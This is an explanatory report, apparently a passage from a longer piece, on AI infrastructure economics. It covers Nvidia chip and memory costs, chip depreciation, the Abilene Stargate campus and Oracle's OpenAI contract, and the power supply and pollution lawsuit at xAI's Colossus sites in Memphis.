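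With chips in short supply, companies that have custom chips are using them in addition to Nvidia's. Amazon's cloud business, which sells access to Amazon's own Trainium chips, agreed in 2026 to install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028. At $32,000 to $55,000 each, these would cost roughly $64 billion to $110 billion. OpenAI's existing and planned commitments to Nvidia come to about 12 gigawatts. Custom chips give their owners an alternative when they negotiate with Nvidia, but Nvidia's gross margin stayed close to 75% through the first three quarters of its 2027 fiscal year.

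### The memory shortage of 2026

Custom chips use HBM too, so their cost also depends on the price of memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply almost all HBM. New memory factories take years to build, so output could not keep up when orders for accelerators doubled.

On the August call, Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer and now also its interim chief executive, described "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and said prices would rise further in 2027. She attributed much of the scarcity to the AI build-out. The scarcity has also affected other buyers, and Nvidia blamed high memory prices for slow sales of personal computers.

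Bernstein expects HBM4, the kind of memory in Vera Rubin, to cost $53 a gigabyte in 2027. Epoch AI's estimate for the B200 implies that the previous kind cost about $15 a gigabyte. A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes, so at Bernstein's price its memory alone would cost about $15,300, more than twice the cost of making an entire B200. The memory for a full rack would cost $1.1 million.

Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to 71–72% in the quarter that ends in January 2027. Production would then cost about 28 cents per dollar of revenue, up from 25. The company expects the margin to recover to 72–73% in the following fiscal year, once the price increases it has arranged take effect. Customers will therefore pay most of the extra cost. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q2 FY 2027* reports that suppliers have told buyers to expect AI server prices to rise by more than 15% in some cases.

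The shortage raises prices and limits how much Nvidia can sell. In August, customers' forecasts implied that Nvidia's sales would double in the next fiscal year, but the company expected to have enough supply for growth of only about 70%. It does not expect supply to catch up before early 2028. Packaging capacity also limits supply, and Zafar describes memory as a newer bottleneck.

### How long a chip keeps its value

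Cloud companies mostly depreciate AI servers over five or six years. Critics, including the investor Michael Burry in November 2025, say that the chips lose their value in two or three, since Nvidia releases a new generation about once a year. Depreciating the $3.4 million of hardware in a GB200 rack evenly over six years creates an expense of $567,000 a year, compared with $1.13 million a year over three. The company pays the same cash either way, but the longer schedule raises its reported profit in the early years. If the critics are right, the industry is less profitable than it reports.

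Part of the disagreement comes from confusing a chip's market value with its working life. An owner who has paid for a chip has reason to keep it running as long as its rent exceeds the running costs. Wing VC puts those costs at $240,000 to $410,000 a year for a GB300 rack, depending mostly on the price of electricity. That is 38 to 65 cents per GPU-hour if all 72 GPUs run all year. SemiAnalysis estimates the full cost of GB200 racks at about $1.86 per GPU-hour for a large cloud company that owns them, and $4.00 for a customer renting at retail prices. Rents can therefore fall a long way before it makes sense to switch a rack off.

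The H100 generation dates from 2022 and was three years old in 2025. For runs from that year on, Denain and Wu used rental prices for this generation of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. At $2 an hour, a chip that is busy all year earns about $17,500, or about $12,000 after running costs at the top of Wing VC's range. Most owners do not keep every chip busy all year, but a chip that earns half as much still has value.

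Cottier and colleagues found that computing per dollar improved by 38% a year, which implies that a chip loses value fastest when it is new rather than evenly over six years. The table compares that trend with two accounting schedules.

| Age in years | Value implied by the price trend | Six-year schedule | Three-year schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 83% | 67% |
| 2 | 53% | 67% | 33% |
| 3 | 38% | 50% | 0% |
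| 4 | 28% | 33% | 0% |
| 5 | 20% | 17% | 0% |
| 6 | 14% | 0% | 0% |

On this trend, critics are right that six-year depreciation schedules understate the early losses, but a three-year schedule writes a chip down to zero while it still has more than a third of its value. Foxconn expects yearly hardware depreciation at a one-gigawatt Rubin site to be $7.8 billion, six times the electricity bill of $1.3 billion. If that covers only the racks, it implies a life of about four years.

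In 2025 and 2026 the shortage has helped owners of old chips. In November 2025, Longport reported Kress as saying that cloud companies were fully using all their Nvidia GPUs, including Hopper and the Ampere generation, which dates from 2020. In August 2026 she said Nvidia hardware was fully used in every cloud it serves. Nvidia has an interest in this claim, and a busy chip may still be earning a low rent. Huang also said that "customers want to race to the next generation as fast as they can". The two statements can both be true while customers cannot get enough new chips and have to keep the old ones. The argument that chips last five or six years will face a harder test when supply catches up with demand.

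### Cheaper operations and larger bills

Vera Rubin far exceeds the usual improvement of 38% a year. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan, Nishball et al., 2026) reports SemiAnalysis's tests of engineering samples on DeepSeek R1, an open model from China. The new rack did 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the GB200 and 5 times as much per dollar. Nvidia claims larger gains, advertising a tenth of Blackwell's cost per token, and on the August call Kress cited a 35-fold reduction compared with Blackwell Ultra.

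Even the fivefold gain per dollar may be too high at current prices. If a megawatt of Rubin does 5.4 times as much work, a fivefold gain implies that a megawatt costs only 8% more than before. Nvidia expects to earn 60% more per gigawatt, though part of that comes from selling additional products. Dividing 5.4 by 1.6 gives a gain of about 3.4 times per dollar spent on Nvidia equipment, which would still be large.

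Spending continues to grow even as each operation gets cheaper, because customers buy far more operations. Huang estimated that an AI agent, which plans and uses tools over many steps, needs 15 to 100 times as much compute as a person using AI directly. Limited power also raises spending, because operators can earn more from a site with a fixed power supply by installing the chips that do the most work per watt, even at a higher price.

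The research firm TrendForce expects capital spending at nine large American and Chinese technology companies to rise by 106% in 2026, to $957 billion, and by a further 60% in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. These totals include buildings and equipment with no connection to AI. If the companies spent all of the money on computing, and performance per dollar improved at its usual 38% a year, they would buy about 2.8 times as much compute in 2026 as in 2025, and about 2.2 times as much in 2027 as in 2026. The price rises Nvidia has scheduled for early 2027 would lower the 2027 figure, because part of the money would pay for more expensive memory.

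## The Abilene campus and the cost of a gigawatt data centre

OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, holds thousands of Nvidia's Blackwell racks. Crusoe, which built the campus, has said each of the eight buildings takes 50,000 GPUs, or 400,000 in all. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the campus's IT power at 824 megawatts and its capital cost at $31.2 billion. Abilene is the first site of Stargate, a programme of very large data centres that OpenAI is building with the cloud company Oracle, the Japanese investment company SoftBank and others.

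### Owners, builders and tenants

Lancium, an energy company, developed the 1,000-acre Abilene site, and Crusoe put up the buildings. Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker* also lists two investment firms, Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure, among the partners. Oracle rents the buildings, owns the chips inside them and rents the computing power to OpenAI. Its lease on the buildings runs for 15 years, according to the website gentic.news.

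Arrangements like this have spread because even the largest cloud companies can no longer pay for construction out of income. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) expects the combined capital expenditure of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet to exceed $800 billion in 2026 and to exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time. Developers, infrastructure funds and private equity firms put in equity, while banks and private credit funds lend against the buildings or the chips.

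Van Nieuwerburgh warns that investors in these structures depend heavily on a few tenants. At Abilene, Crusoe and its partners depend on Oracle's rent, and Oracle depends on OpenAI. If the lease runs for 15 years and the chips last five or six, Oracle will also have to fill the buildings with chips two or three times, whether or not OpenAI is still its customer.

### Construction from 2024 to 2026

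Contractors began clearing land for the first two buildings around the end of May 2024, and the walls started going up in September. Oracle delivered the first racks in June 2025, and Crusoe announced at the end of September that the first phase was live. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* calls this the fastest construction that Cleanview, which tracks data centre projects, has measured. Epoch AI thinks that only one building was fully working by then, because construction equipment still surrounded the other. Its estimates for the whole campus are:

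| Date | Buildings in operation | IT power | Capital cost to date |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | $3.9 billion |
| December 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | $7.8 billion |
| May 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | $15.6 billion |
| September 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | $23.4 billion |
| November 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | $31.2 billion |

The later buildings took longer. During the first winter, power and cooling faults took the site offline for days at a time, according to *The Information*, as cited by Cleanview. Such outages are expensive because the chips cost the same whether or not they are running. By Epoch AI's figures, the servers and network in one building cost about $2.7 billion, or roughly $1.8 million a day over their life.

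Crusoe had planned to finish the third and fourth buildings in March 2026. Epoch AI dates their opening to late May, but Cleanview reported that they were still not online in June. Oracle's figures suggest that Epoch AI's date is a few weeks early. Oracle delivered 131,000 GPUs at Abilene between June and August, 1.9 times the previous quarter's number, according to 龙 in *甲骨文电话会*, a Chinese report on Oracle's September earnings call. That implies about 69,000 GPUs between March and May, enough for roughly one and a half buildings. Deliveries over the two quarters total 200,000 GPUs, the capacity of four buildings.

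Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, said on that call that Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings. He gave no date for the others. Epoch AI estimates that the eighth was finished in early November, assuming that it took as long from a similar stage as the third had. On 20 November, Oracle described the campus as "nearly complete", so some work probably remained.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 and later GPT-6 Astra at Abilene, but it gave up a plan to expand the campus from 1.2 to 2.1 gigawatts. Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 megawatts. Amazon began building a campus for Anthropic in Indiana at about the same time as Crusoe began at Abilene. The Indiana campus passed one gigawatt in March 2026, when Abilene had about a fifth as much capacity.

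### Estimating a site from satellite images and permits

Epoch AI works out the size of individual sites from satellite images, permits and company statements, using the steps in Epoch AI's *Methodology*. It starts with cooling. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and most large AI data centres have cooling equipment on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI counts the units and their fans, then estimates how much heat they can remove from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. Two formulas turn this into electrical power:

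IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power to the power of its computing equipment. When it has no better evidence, Epoch AI uses a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

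Epoch AI could check the first step at a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska. It estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts from the site's seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. A permit for the site gave the water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute. By industry convention, three gallons a minute equal one cooling-tower ton, which removes 4,396 watts of heat, so the permit implies 212 megawatts.

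When Epoch AI knows the number of chips, it prefers to calculate IT power by multiplying that number by the server power per chip and by 1.14, to cover other computing equipment. At about 1.7 kilowatts per GPU in a GB200 rack, the 50,000 GPUs in one Abilene building need about 98 megawatts, compared with the 103 megawatts Crusoe reported.

Epoch AI has six estimates of the facility power of an Abilene building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and considers 147 the most reliable. Eight such buildings need about 1.2 gigawatts. Sources differ on the size of the campus because some give this facility power and others give its IT power, 824 megawatts.

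Few sites are as well documented as Abilene. Epoch AI's estimates of cooling capacity could in theory be off by a factor of two, although where it had another figure to compare, they came out between 77% and 118% of it. It expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The method fails when analysts misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI first estimated a Microsoft building in Wisconsin at an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, and analysts can't tell from an image which company is using the chips. They sometimes infer dates from slight evidence, such as the number of cars parked outside.

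Epoch AI estimates cost even less directly, by multiplying each site's IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt, of which $26 billion is for servers and networking and $12 billion for construction, land and utility connections. It uses the same rate whichever chips a site contains, because the cost of chips per watt has barely changed over time. The $31.2 billion for Abilene is therefore 824 megawatts multiplied by a typical price, and Oracle and Crusoe may have paid a quite different amount.

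### Why estimates per gigawatt differ

Published estimates of what a gigawatt costs range from about $35 billion to $60 billion.

| Estimate | Cost per gigawatt | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, 2025 | $35 billion | GB200 racks |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | $38 billion | IT power, any chip |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026 | $41 billion | typical AI campus, two-thirds of it IT equipment |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | $44 billion | server power, any chip |
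| Digital Citizen, 2026 | $47 billion | Vera Rubin racks |
| Stargate plan, 2025 | $50 billion | $500 billion for 10 gigawatts |
| Nvidia | $50–60 billion | complete data centre |

Some of the differences come from the unit. Epoch AI's estimate hardly changed when its figure fell from $44 billion to $38 billion within a year. The older figure is per gigawatt of server power and the newer one is per gigawatt of IT power. IT power is 1.14 times server power, and $44 billion divided by 1.14 is $38.6 billion.

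Bernstein's estimate is the lowest in the table, but it appears to cover a gigawatt of facility power. Its figures imply roughly 5,900 GB200 racks, which would draw only about 730 megawatts, with the rest going to other equipment and cooling. With Epoch AI's overheads, Bernstein's $35 billion becomes about $42 billion per gigawatt of IT power, higher than Epoch AI's own estimate.

The chip generation makes a larger difference. Epoch AI's $12 billion for construction plus Nvidia's expected revenue per gigawatt comes to $37 billion per gigawatt for a Blackwell site, close to Epoch AI's total, and $52 billion for a Vera Rubin site, within Nvidia's range. Epoch AI's single rate will therefore probably be too low for new sites. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* estimates that the next Texas campus, 20 kilometres from Abilene, will cost $53 billion for 1.4 gigawatts of IT power. Oracle is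 about to receive Vera Rubin racks for that campus, which would cost about $73 billion at $52 billion per gigawatt.

Estimates also differ in whether they include a power plant. Most assume that the local grid supplies the electricity, but Crusoe installed its own gas turbines at Abilene. According to Cleanview, a typical data centre building costs $9–11 billion per gigawatt without chips. Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, told students at Stanford that his company's cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including the gas plants. Using that price and Epoch AI's figure for the servers, Abilene would have cost about $37 billion if Lochmiller meant a gigawatt of IT power, or about $44 billion if he meant facility power. Both are well above $31.2 billion, and the difference is roughly what OpenAI's partners paid to avoid waiting for the grid.

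The Stargate plan's round figure of $50 billion per gigawatt has remained in use. *OpenAI On the Road to Trillion-Dollar Spending* used it in 2025, and *OpenAI's giant Ohio AI project could exceed $500 billion in investments* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a planned 10-gigawatt site in Ohio that could cost more than $500 billion.

### What a gigawatt costs each year

Epoch AI has also estimated the yearly cost of a typical one-gigawatt site that a large American cloud company owns and operates, with GB200 racks and grid power. The total is $8.5 billion. An earlier version, for a 100-megawatt site with H100 servers, came to $10.8 million per megawatt, compared with $8.5 million now. Epoch AI estimates each item separately:

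| Item | How Epoch AI estimates it |
|---|---|
| Servers and network | Number of racks that one gigawatt can run, at prices from SemiAnalysis |
| Facility | Construction cost index for the main US markets, plus 7–10% for liquid cooling |
| Substations | Number and size of transformers, at a grid operator's standard prices |
| Fibre | Distance to other data centres, times a price per kilometre, plus equipment |
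| Land | Acres per megawatt at 18 existing sites, times an average price per acre |
| Maintenance | Lifecycle estimate, which Epoch AI compared with company filings |
| Labour | Number of employees from a consultancy's analysis, times typical wages |
| Tax | Property and payroll taxes, less estimated abatements |
| Electricity and water | Estimated use, times average prices |

The model includes no sales tax because most states exempt data centre equipment. A 6% tax on a $26 billion purchase would add $1.6 billion, more than several of the items in the table.

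Applying Epoch AI's capital recovery factors to the purchase prices for a gigawatt gives:

- servers and network: $26 billion × 0.24 = $6.2 billion a year
- construction and utility works: $12 billion × 0.13 = $1.6 billion a year

Electricity adds about $0.6 billion at the model's average price. That leaves no more than about $0.5 billion for maintenance, labour, water, tax and other costs, and perhaps much less, since the published factors are rounded. Servers and networking make up about two-thirds of the construction budget but almost three-quarters of the yearly cost.

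This makes the total very sensitive to how long the servers last, which is a matter of dispute. Epoch AI gives about $13 billion a year for a three-year life and $7 billion for a seven-year life. A cost of capital of 9% comes close to reproducing both figures and fills in the years between:

| Life of servers and network | Recovery factor | Yearly cost of the site |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.395 | $12.5 billion |
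| 4 years | 0.309 | $10.3 billion |
| 5 years | 0.257 | $8.9 billion |
| 6 years | 0.223 | $8.1 billion |
| 7 years | 0.199 | $7.4 billion |

The annual cost rises by $3.6 billion if the chips last three years instead of five, but falls by only $1.5 billion if they last seven.

In September, Magouyrk offered some evidence for longer chip lives. Oracle had renewed or resold every GPU contract that expired over the summer at a price 20% higher, and most of those chips were at least four years old. But accelerators were scarce at the time.

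At Epoch AI's rate, Abilene's 824 megawatts would cost about $7 billion a year. The estimate falls to $5.8 billion if we assume a seven-year life and rises to $10.7 billion if we assume a three-year life. The actual cost is probably higher, because the model leaves out on-site power plants.

### Stargate's 10 gigawatts and the Oracle contract

President Trump announced Stargate at the White House on 21 January 2025, with a commitment to spend $500 billion on 10 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2029. OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX own the joint venture, Stargate LLC. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), an April survey of the seven American sites, shows that ownership of the individual sites differs from this. Capacities are for the whole facility.

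| Site | Developer | Planned capacity | Owner of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | 1.2 GW | Oracle |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | 2.0 GW | Oracle |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK | 2.2 GW | Oracle |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | 1.3 GW | Oracle |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | 1.4 GW | Oracle |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy (SoftBank) | 1.2 GW | SoftBank |
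| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank and Foxconn | under 0.3 GW | SoftBank |

In April 2026, OpenAI announced that it had already passed its goal of 10 gigawatts, counting capacity it had secured. Only about 0.6 gigawatts was running at the time, all of it at Abilene. In August, OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SoftBank's energy company, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026).

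Planned sites can be delayed. On the September call, Magouyrk said that construction in New Mexico was going well and that delays there would not affect the year's forecasts. Two weeks later, Oracle sent the site's developer a force majeure notice, citing energy delays as events beyond its control, as Wheatley (2026) reports in *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*.

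Oracle's part in Stargate depends on one contract. In 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle, starting in 2027 and requiring 4.5 gigawatts, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI bets $300 billion on Oracle contract to power artificial intelligence expansion*. CreditSights' *Oracle 2025 Analyst Meeting* gives the term as five years. That averages $60 billion a year, more than the $50 billion OpenAI has committed to all its compute in 2026. In 2025 *OpenAI On the Road to Trillion-Dollar Spending* put the payments to Oracle at $30 billion a year, which may reflect an earlier agreement or a gradual start.

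At $60 billion a year, Oracle would receive about $13.3 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI estimates that a Blackwell site costs $8.5 billion a year, which would leave a comfortable margin, but the new sites will use more expensive chips. If Nvidia's equipment costs $40 billion per gigawatt and the other costs stay the same, the yearly cost rises to about $11.9 billion. If the chips lasted only three years, it would exceed what OpenAI pays. These estimates are rough because the contract's exact terms are private and Oracle may keep using the chips or resell them after the five years.

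Oracle also has to pay for the sites before the revenue arrives. In February, Fortune (2026) described it as having "already borrowed, already built" without waiting to see whether OpenAI could raise its next funding round. *Oracle spent $55.7B on data centres, plans to raise $40B more* (Stan, 2026) reports that Oracle's capital expenditure reached $55.7 billion in the fiscal year to May 2026, $5.7 billion above its own guidance, and that it planned to raise another $40 billion. It expects to spend $90–95 billion in the current fiscal year. IntuitionLabs' *Oracle-OpenAI $300B Deal Explained* (2025) puts Oracle's backlog of signed contracts at $664 billion at the end of August, and the OpenAI contract alone would be about 45% of that.

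In November Oracle sold $20 billion of debt and shares, then said that it had all the money it needed to fulfil the OpenAI contract and that any media report to the contrary would be wrong. Dina (2026), in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*, notes that Oracle did not say which reports it meant. Part of the funding is vendor financing, meaning credit from suppliers. Oracle does not expect to take in more cash than it spends until the first half of 2028.

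Even with the money to build the sites, Oracle is at risk if OpenAI cannot pay for them. Oracle took on less of this risk in the more than $30 billion of AI contracts it signed over the summer, which need no further capital from it because the customers pay in advance or bring their own chips.

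## The Colossus sites in Memphis and the supply of power

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, ran a large data centre on its own generators before Crusoe put gas turbines beside its Abilene buildings. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* describes xAI's site in Memphis, Tennessee, as the first major AI data centre with "behind-the-meter" power, meaning power generated on the customer's side of the utility's meter. Utilities had told xAI that a grid supply would take years. SpaceX, another Musk company, bought xAI in February 2026 and now runs the Memphis sites through a division called SpaceXAI. It uses them to train its Grok models and rents part of the capacity to others, including Anthropic.

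The newer site, Colossus 2, was the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, with an estimated 946 megawatts of IT power and a capital cost of $35.8 billion. By November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic ahead, at 1,037 megawatts. The difference of about 10% is smaller than the usual error in these estimates, so the order is uncertain.

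### Colossus 1

xAI put its first cluster in a former Electrolux appliance factory. Mobile gas generators arrived in June 2024, and the chips were running by September. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its June 2026 share sale, gives the time as 122 days and compares it with about two years for a typical 100-megawatt data centre. The comparison flatters xAI a little, because the two years are for construction on empty land and xAI started with a building. But a finished building would have been no use without electricity.

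Grid power came later, and by May 2025 the city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, was supplying 150 megawatts. xAI had asked for another 150. Cleanview concludes from satellite images that the second substation is now complete, which gives the site 300 megawatts from the grid. Aerial photographs had shown as many as 35 turbines. xAI has since removed all but 12, which have a combined capacity of about 198 megawatts.

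The site also has 119 Tesla Megapacks, container-sized batteries that can deliver about 120 megawatts between them. They supply extra power when the chips' demand jumps or a turbine stops and recharge when demand falls, so they don't add to the site's generating capacity.

More than 30 temporary turbines ran at Colossus 1 under a 364-day exemption from air permits. In July 2025 the county health department issued a permit for 15 permanent ones. That December the county's pollution board voted 6 to 1 to reject an appeal against the permit, according to the Tri-State Defender, a Memphis newspaper.

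### Colossus 2

Colossus 2 is also in Memphis, but its power comes from Southaven, across the state line in Mississippi. xAI bought a former Duke Energy power plant site there, filled it with turbines on trailers and ran power lines to the data centre. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) suggests that xAI may have chosen Mississippi to get faster approval. SpaceX says the first cluster was running after 91 days.

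The site had no grid power at all when Cleanview examined it in May 2026. The Memphis utility had studied supplying between 260 megawatts and 1.1 gigawatts, but xAI had not made a final request. As the data centre grew, the company kept adding turbines:

| Date | Temporary turbines | Generating capacity | IT power of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 27 | 495 MW | 239 MW |
| May 2026 | 59 | about 1,300 MW | 490 MW |
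| July 2026 | 69 | 1,775 MW | 946 MW |

By July the company had installed almost 1.9 watts of generation for every watt of computing equipment. Some of the extra generation powers cooling and makes up for electrical losses. The rest is spare capacity, which a site without a grid connection needs when a turbine fails or is being maintained. The turbine figures come from Cleanview and Gaffney, in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*, and the IT power figures come from Epoch AI.

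### The electricity bill of a one-gigawatt site

Power on this scale sounds expensive, but it is a small part of what a data centre costs. Epoch AI's model of a typical one-gigawatt site, which also supplied the yearly cost of $8.5 billion, uses these inputs:

- IT power of 1,000,000 kilowatts
- an average power usage effectiveness of 1.14 (the peak figure, which sets the size of the grid connection, is higher)
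- a utilisation rate of 71%, because the equipment does not draw its full power all the time
- 8,760 hours in a year
- a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the average industrial price in 2024, weighted towards the states with the most data centre projects

Multiplying the first four figures gives 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year. At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs about $590 million, or about 7% of the total yearly cost. Each extra cent per kilowatt-hour adds $71 million a year, so even at 12 cents, a price almost 50% higher, electricity would be about a tenth of the total.

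### What it costs to wait for power

By Epoch AI's figures, the servers, network and buildings of a one-gigawatt site cost $7.8 billion a year, or $650 million a month. That is 93% of the site's annual cost, and it hardly falls if the power is late. If the chips and buildings are ready but have no electricity, the owner loses more in one month than a year's electricity would cost.

Suppose a developer can buy power now at 16.7 cents per kilowatt-hour or wait for grid power at 8.34 cents. Buying now adds about $590 million a year to the bill, slightly less than the cost of leaving the equipment idle for one month. Over the five-year life of the chips, the extra cost would be about $3 billion, or about four and a half months of idle equipment.

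The $650 million figure is for a developer whose chips have already arrived. A developer that could postpone its order until the power was ready would lose much less, partly because it could buy newer chips for the same money. But accelerators have been so scarce in 2026 that few buyers want to give up their place in the queue.

The figure for lost revenue is larger. Gaffney reports Cleanview's estimate that AI data centres can earn $10–12 million a year per megawatt, or $830 million to $1 billion a month for a gigawatt. Costa Samaras, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told her that companies hurry because "every day that they're not online, they would be losing potential revenue".

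### What on-site power costs

Generating power on site has two main costs, the turbines and the gas. A small trailer-mounted turbine converts about 35% of the energy in its fuel into electricity, so at an assumed gas price of $4 per million British thermal units, the fuel costs about 3.9 cents per kilowatt-hour.

The cost of the turbines depends on how many the owner installs. The table uses the Colossus 2 ratio of about 1.9 watts of generation per watt of IT power and the same power demand as Epoch AI's one-gigawatt site. It converts the price of the turbines to an annual cost using 0.13, Epoch AI's recovery factor for buildings.

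| Installed cost per kilowatt | Turbines, per year | Gas, per year | Cost per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $244 million | $277 million | 7.3 cents |
| $2,000 | $488 million | $277 million | 10.8 cents |
| $3,000 | $732 million | $277 million | 14.2 cents |

These figures leave out maintenance, batteries and pollution controls, and temporary equipment probably costs more per year than equipment that stays for 15 years. John Ketchum, chief executive of the American utility NextEra Energy, said in 2025 that a new gas plant cost about $2,400 per kilowatt, roughly three times the 2022 figure. The large plants he meant use gas more efficiently than trailer-mounted turbines, so their power would cost about as much as in the middle row.

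The cost may be higher in Abilene, where Crusoe's buildings and gas plants cost $8–10 billion more per gigawatt than typical buildings, based on its chief executive's figure. If all of the difference went on power, it would add $1.0–1.3 billion a year before fuel, equal to the cost of leaving the equipment idle for up to two months for every year of operation. That would not be worthwhile for a developer that could get grid power within a few months, but it would be for one facing the waits of five years or more that Cleanview reports for Virginia and for PJM, the grid that covers all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois.

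SpaceX has disclosed that it agreed in April 2026 to buy mobile turbines and related equipment for about $2 billion, and that it has signed orders for another $925 million of turbines through 2029. The two commitments equal about 8% of the estimated capital cost of Colossus 2. It hasn't disclosed how much capacity the money will buy, so the cost per kilowatt is unknown.

### The dispute over the turbines

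The Southaven turbines started up quickly because xAI ran them without air permits. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that it did not need any, since the turbines were on trailers and each would stay for less than 12 months. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI under the federal Clean Air Act. The NAACP estimated that the 27 turbines it then knew about could emit 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, a main cause of smog (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The estimate has since risen with the number of turbines, to more than 5,000 tons according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*.

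In May the NAACP asked for an emergency order to shut the turbines down. xAI replied that its data centres "cannot currently function" without them. The Justice Department then asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that a shutdown would threaten national security, and a Pentagon official testified that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, wrote to the court in support of xAI, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

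The court refused the department's request on 19 October. On 30 October Judge Debra Brown rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss, so the lawsuit can go ahead. She accepted that the state regulator had told xAI of its view, but held that the court did not have to follow it and that the plant is not a mobile source under the federal rules. The NAACP wants the court to order pollution controls and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

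In March, Mississippi's permit board approved 41 turbines for a permanent plant with a capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts. It upheld that decision after a hearing on 9 and 10 November (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven*). In July, SpaceXAI agreed with the regulator to remove all 69 temporary turbines (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). The company expects this to take a year.

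These two decisions may leave the site short of power. With Epoch AI's usual allowances for cooling, Colossus 2 needs between 1.1 and 1.3 gigawatts at its peak, so the permitted plant could just about run it, with little or nothing in reserve. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 1,531 megawatts of IT power in early 2027, which would need at least 1.8 gigawatts. SpaceX will have to get the rest elsewhere, and has ordered five much larger turbines, totalling 1.9 gigawatts, from the South Korean manufacturer Doosan Enerbility.

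The fines are small next to the cost of idle equipment. At Epoch AI's rates, leaving Colossus 2 idle would cost about $20 million a day. A year of daily penalties for a single violation would come to $45 million, equal to a little over two days of idle time. If the court treated each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, a year's penalties would reach $1.2 billion, or about two months of idle time. SpaceXAI may also have to pay $6.1 million for alleged breaches of its water permits in Southaven (*SpaceXAI could face $6.1M in Southaven water permit fines*, 2026), equal to about seven hours. An order to switch the turbines off would do far more damage, and SpaceX warns investors in its prospectus that such an order would hurt its AI business.

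None of these calculations include the costs to neighbours. Gaffney describes a constant drone that a $7 million sound wall does little to muffle, and residents have filed a class action over lost sleep and falling property values. The NAACP cites a study that estimates the health damage from the permanent turbines' particle pollution at $30–44 million a year, which would add about 5–8% to the site's electricity bill if SpaceX had to pay it. Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI's Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition* reports that, according to the company's application, the 41 turbines could emit more than 6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year.

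### Why new power takes so long

A data centre that wants grid power joins a queue. The grid operator must study whether existing lines and plants can carry the load, and the utility may then have to build a substation, a transmission line or a power station. Each study depends on the projects ahead in the queue, so when a developer withdraws, the operator may have to redo some of the work. Many developers apply in several places at once, which makes the queue longer than real demand alone would.

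A substation also needs large transformers, which change the voltage of the incoming power. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie found in 2025 that buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for one. Only a few factories make them, often to order for a particular site.

On-site generation avoids part of the queue for a grid connection, but large gas turbines also have a queue. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the world's large gas turbines, and by 2025 buyers without a reservation faced waits of several years. xAI avoided that wait by using small turbines, many of them rented. Its main rental supplier, Solaris Energy Infrastructure, has promised it about 1,140 megawatts, or 67% of Solaris's order book, so much of that supply would be unavailable to a second company trying the same approach.

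Fuel supply can also be a limit. Cleanview found that only a small local gas line served Colossus 2, with no connection to a large pipeline. Oracle has cited energy delays at its New Mexico site, which also shows that having the money for chips doesn't guarantee the power to run them.

### Who pays for plants and lines

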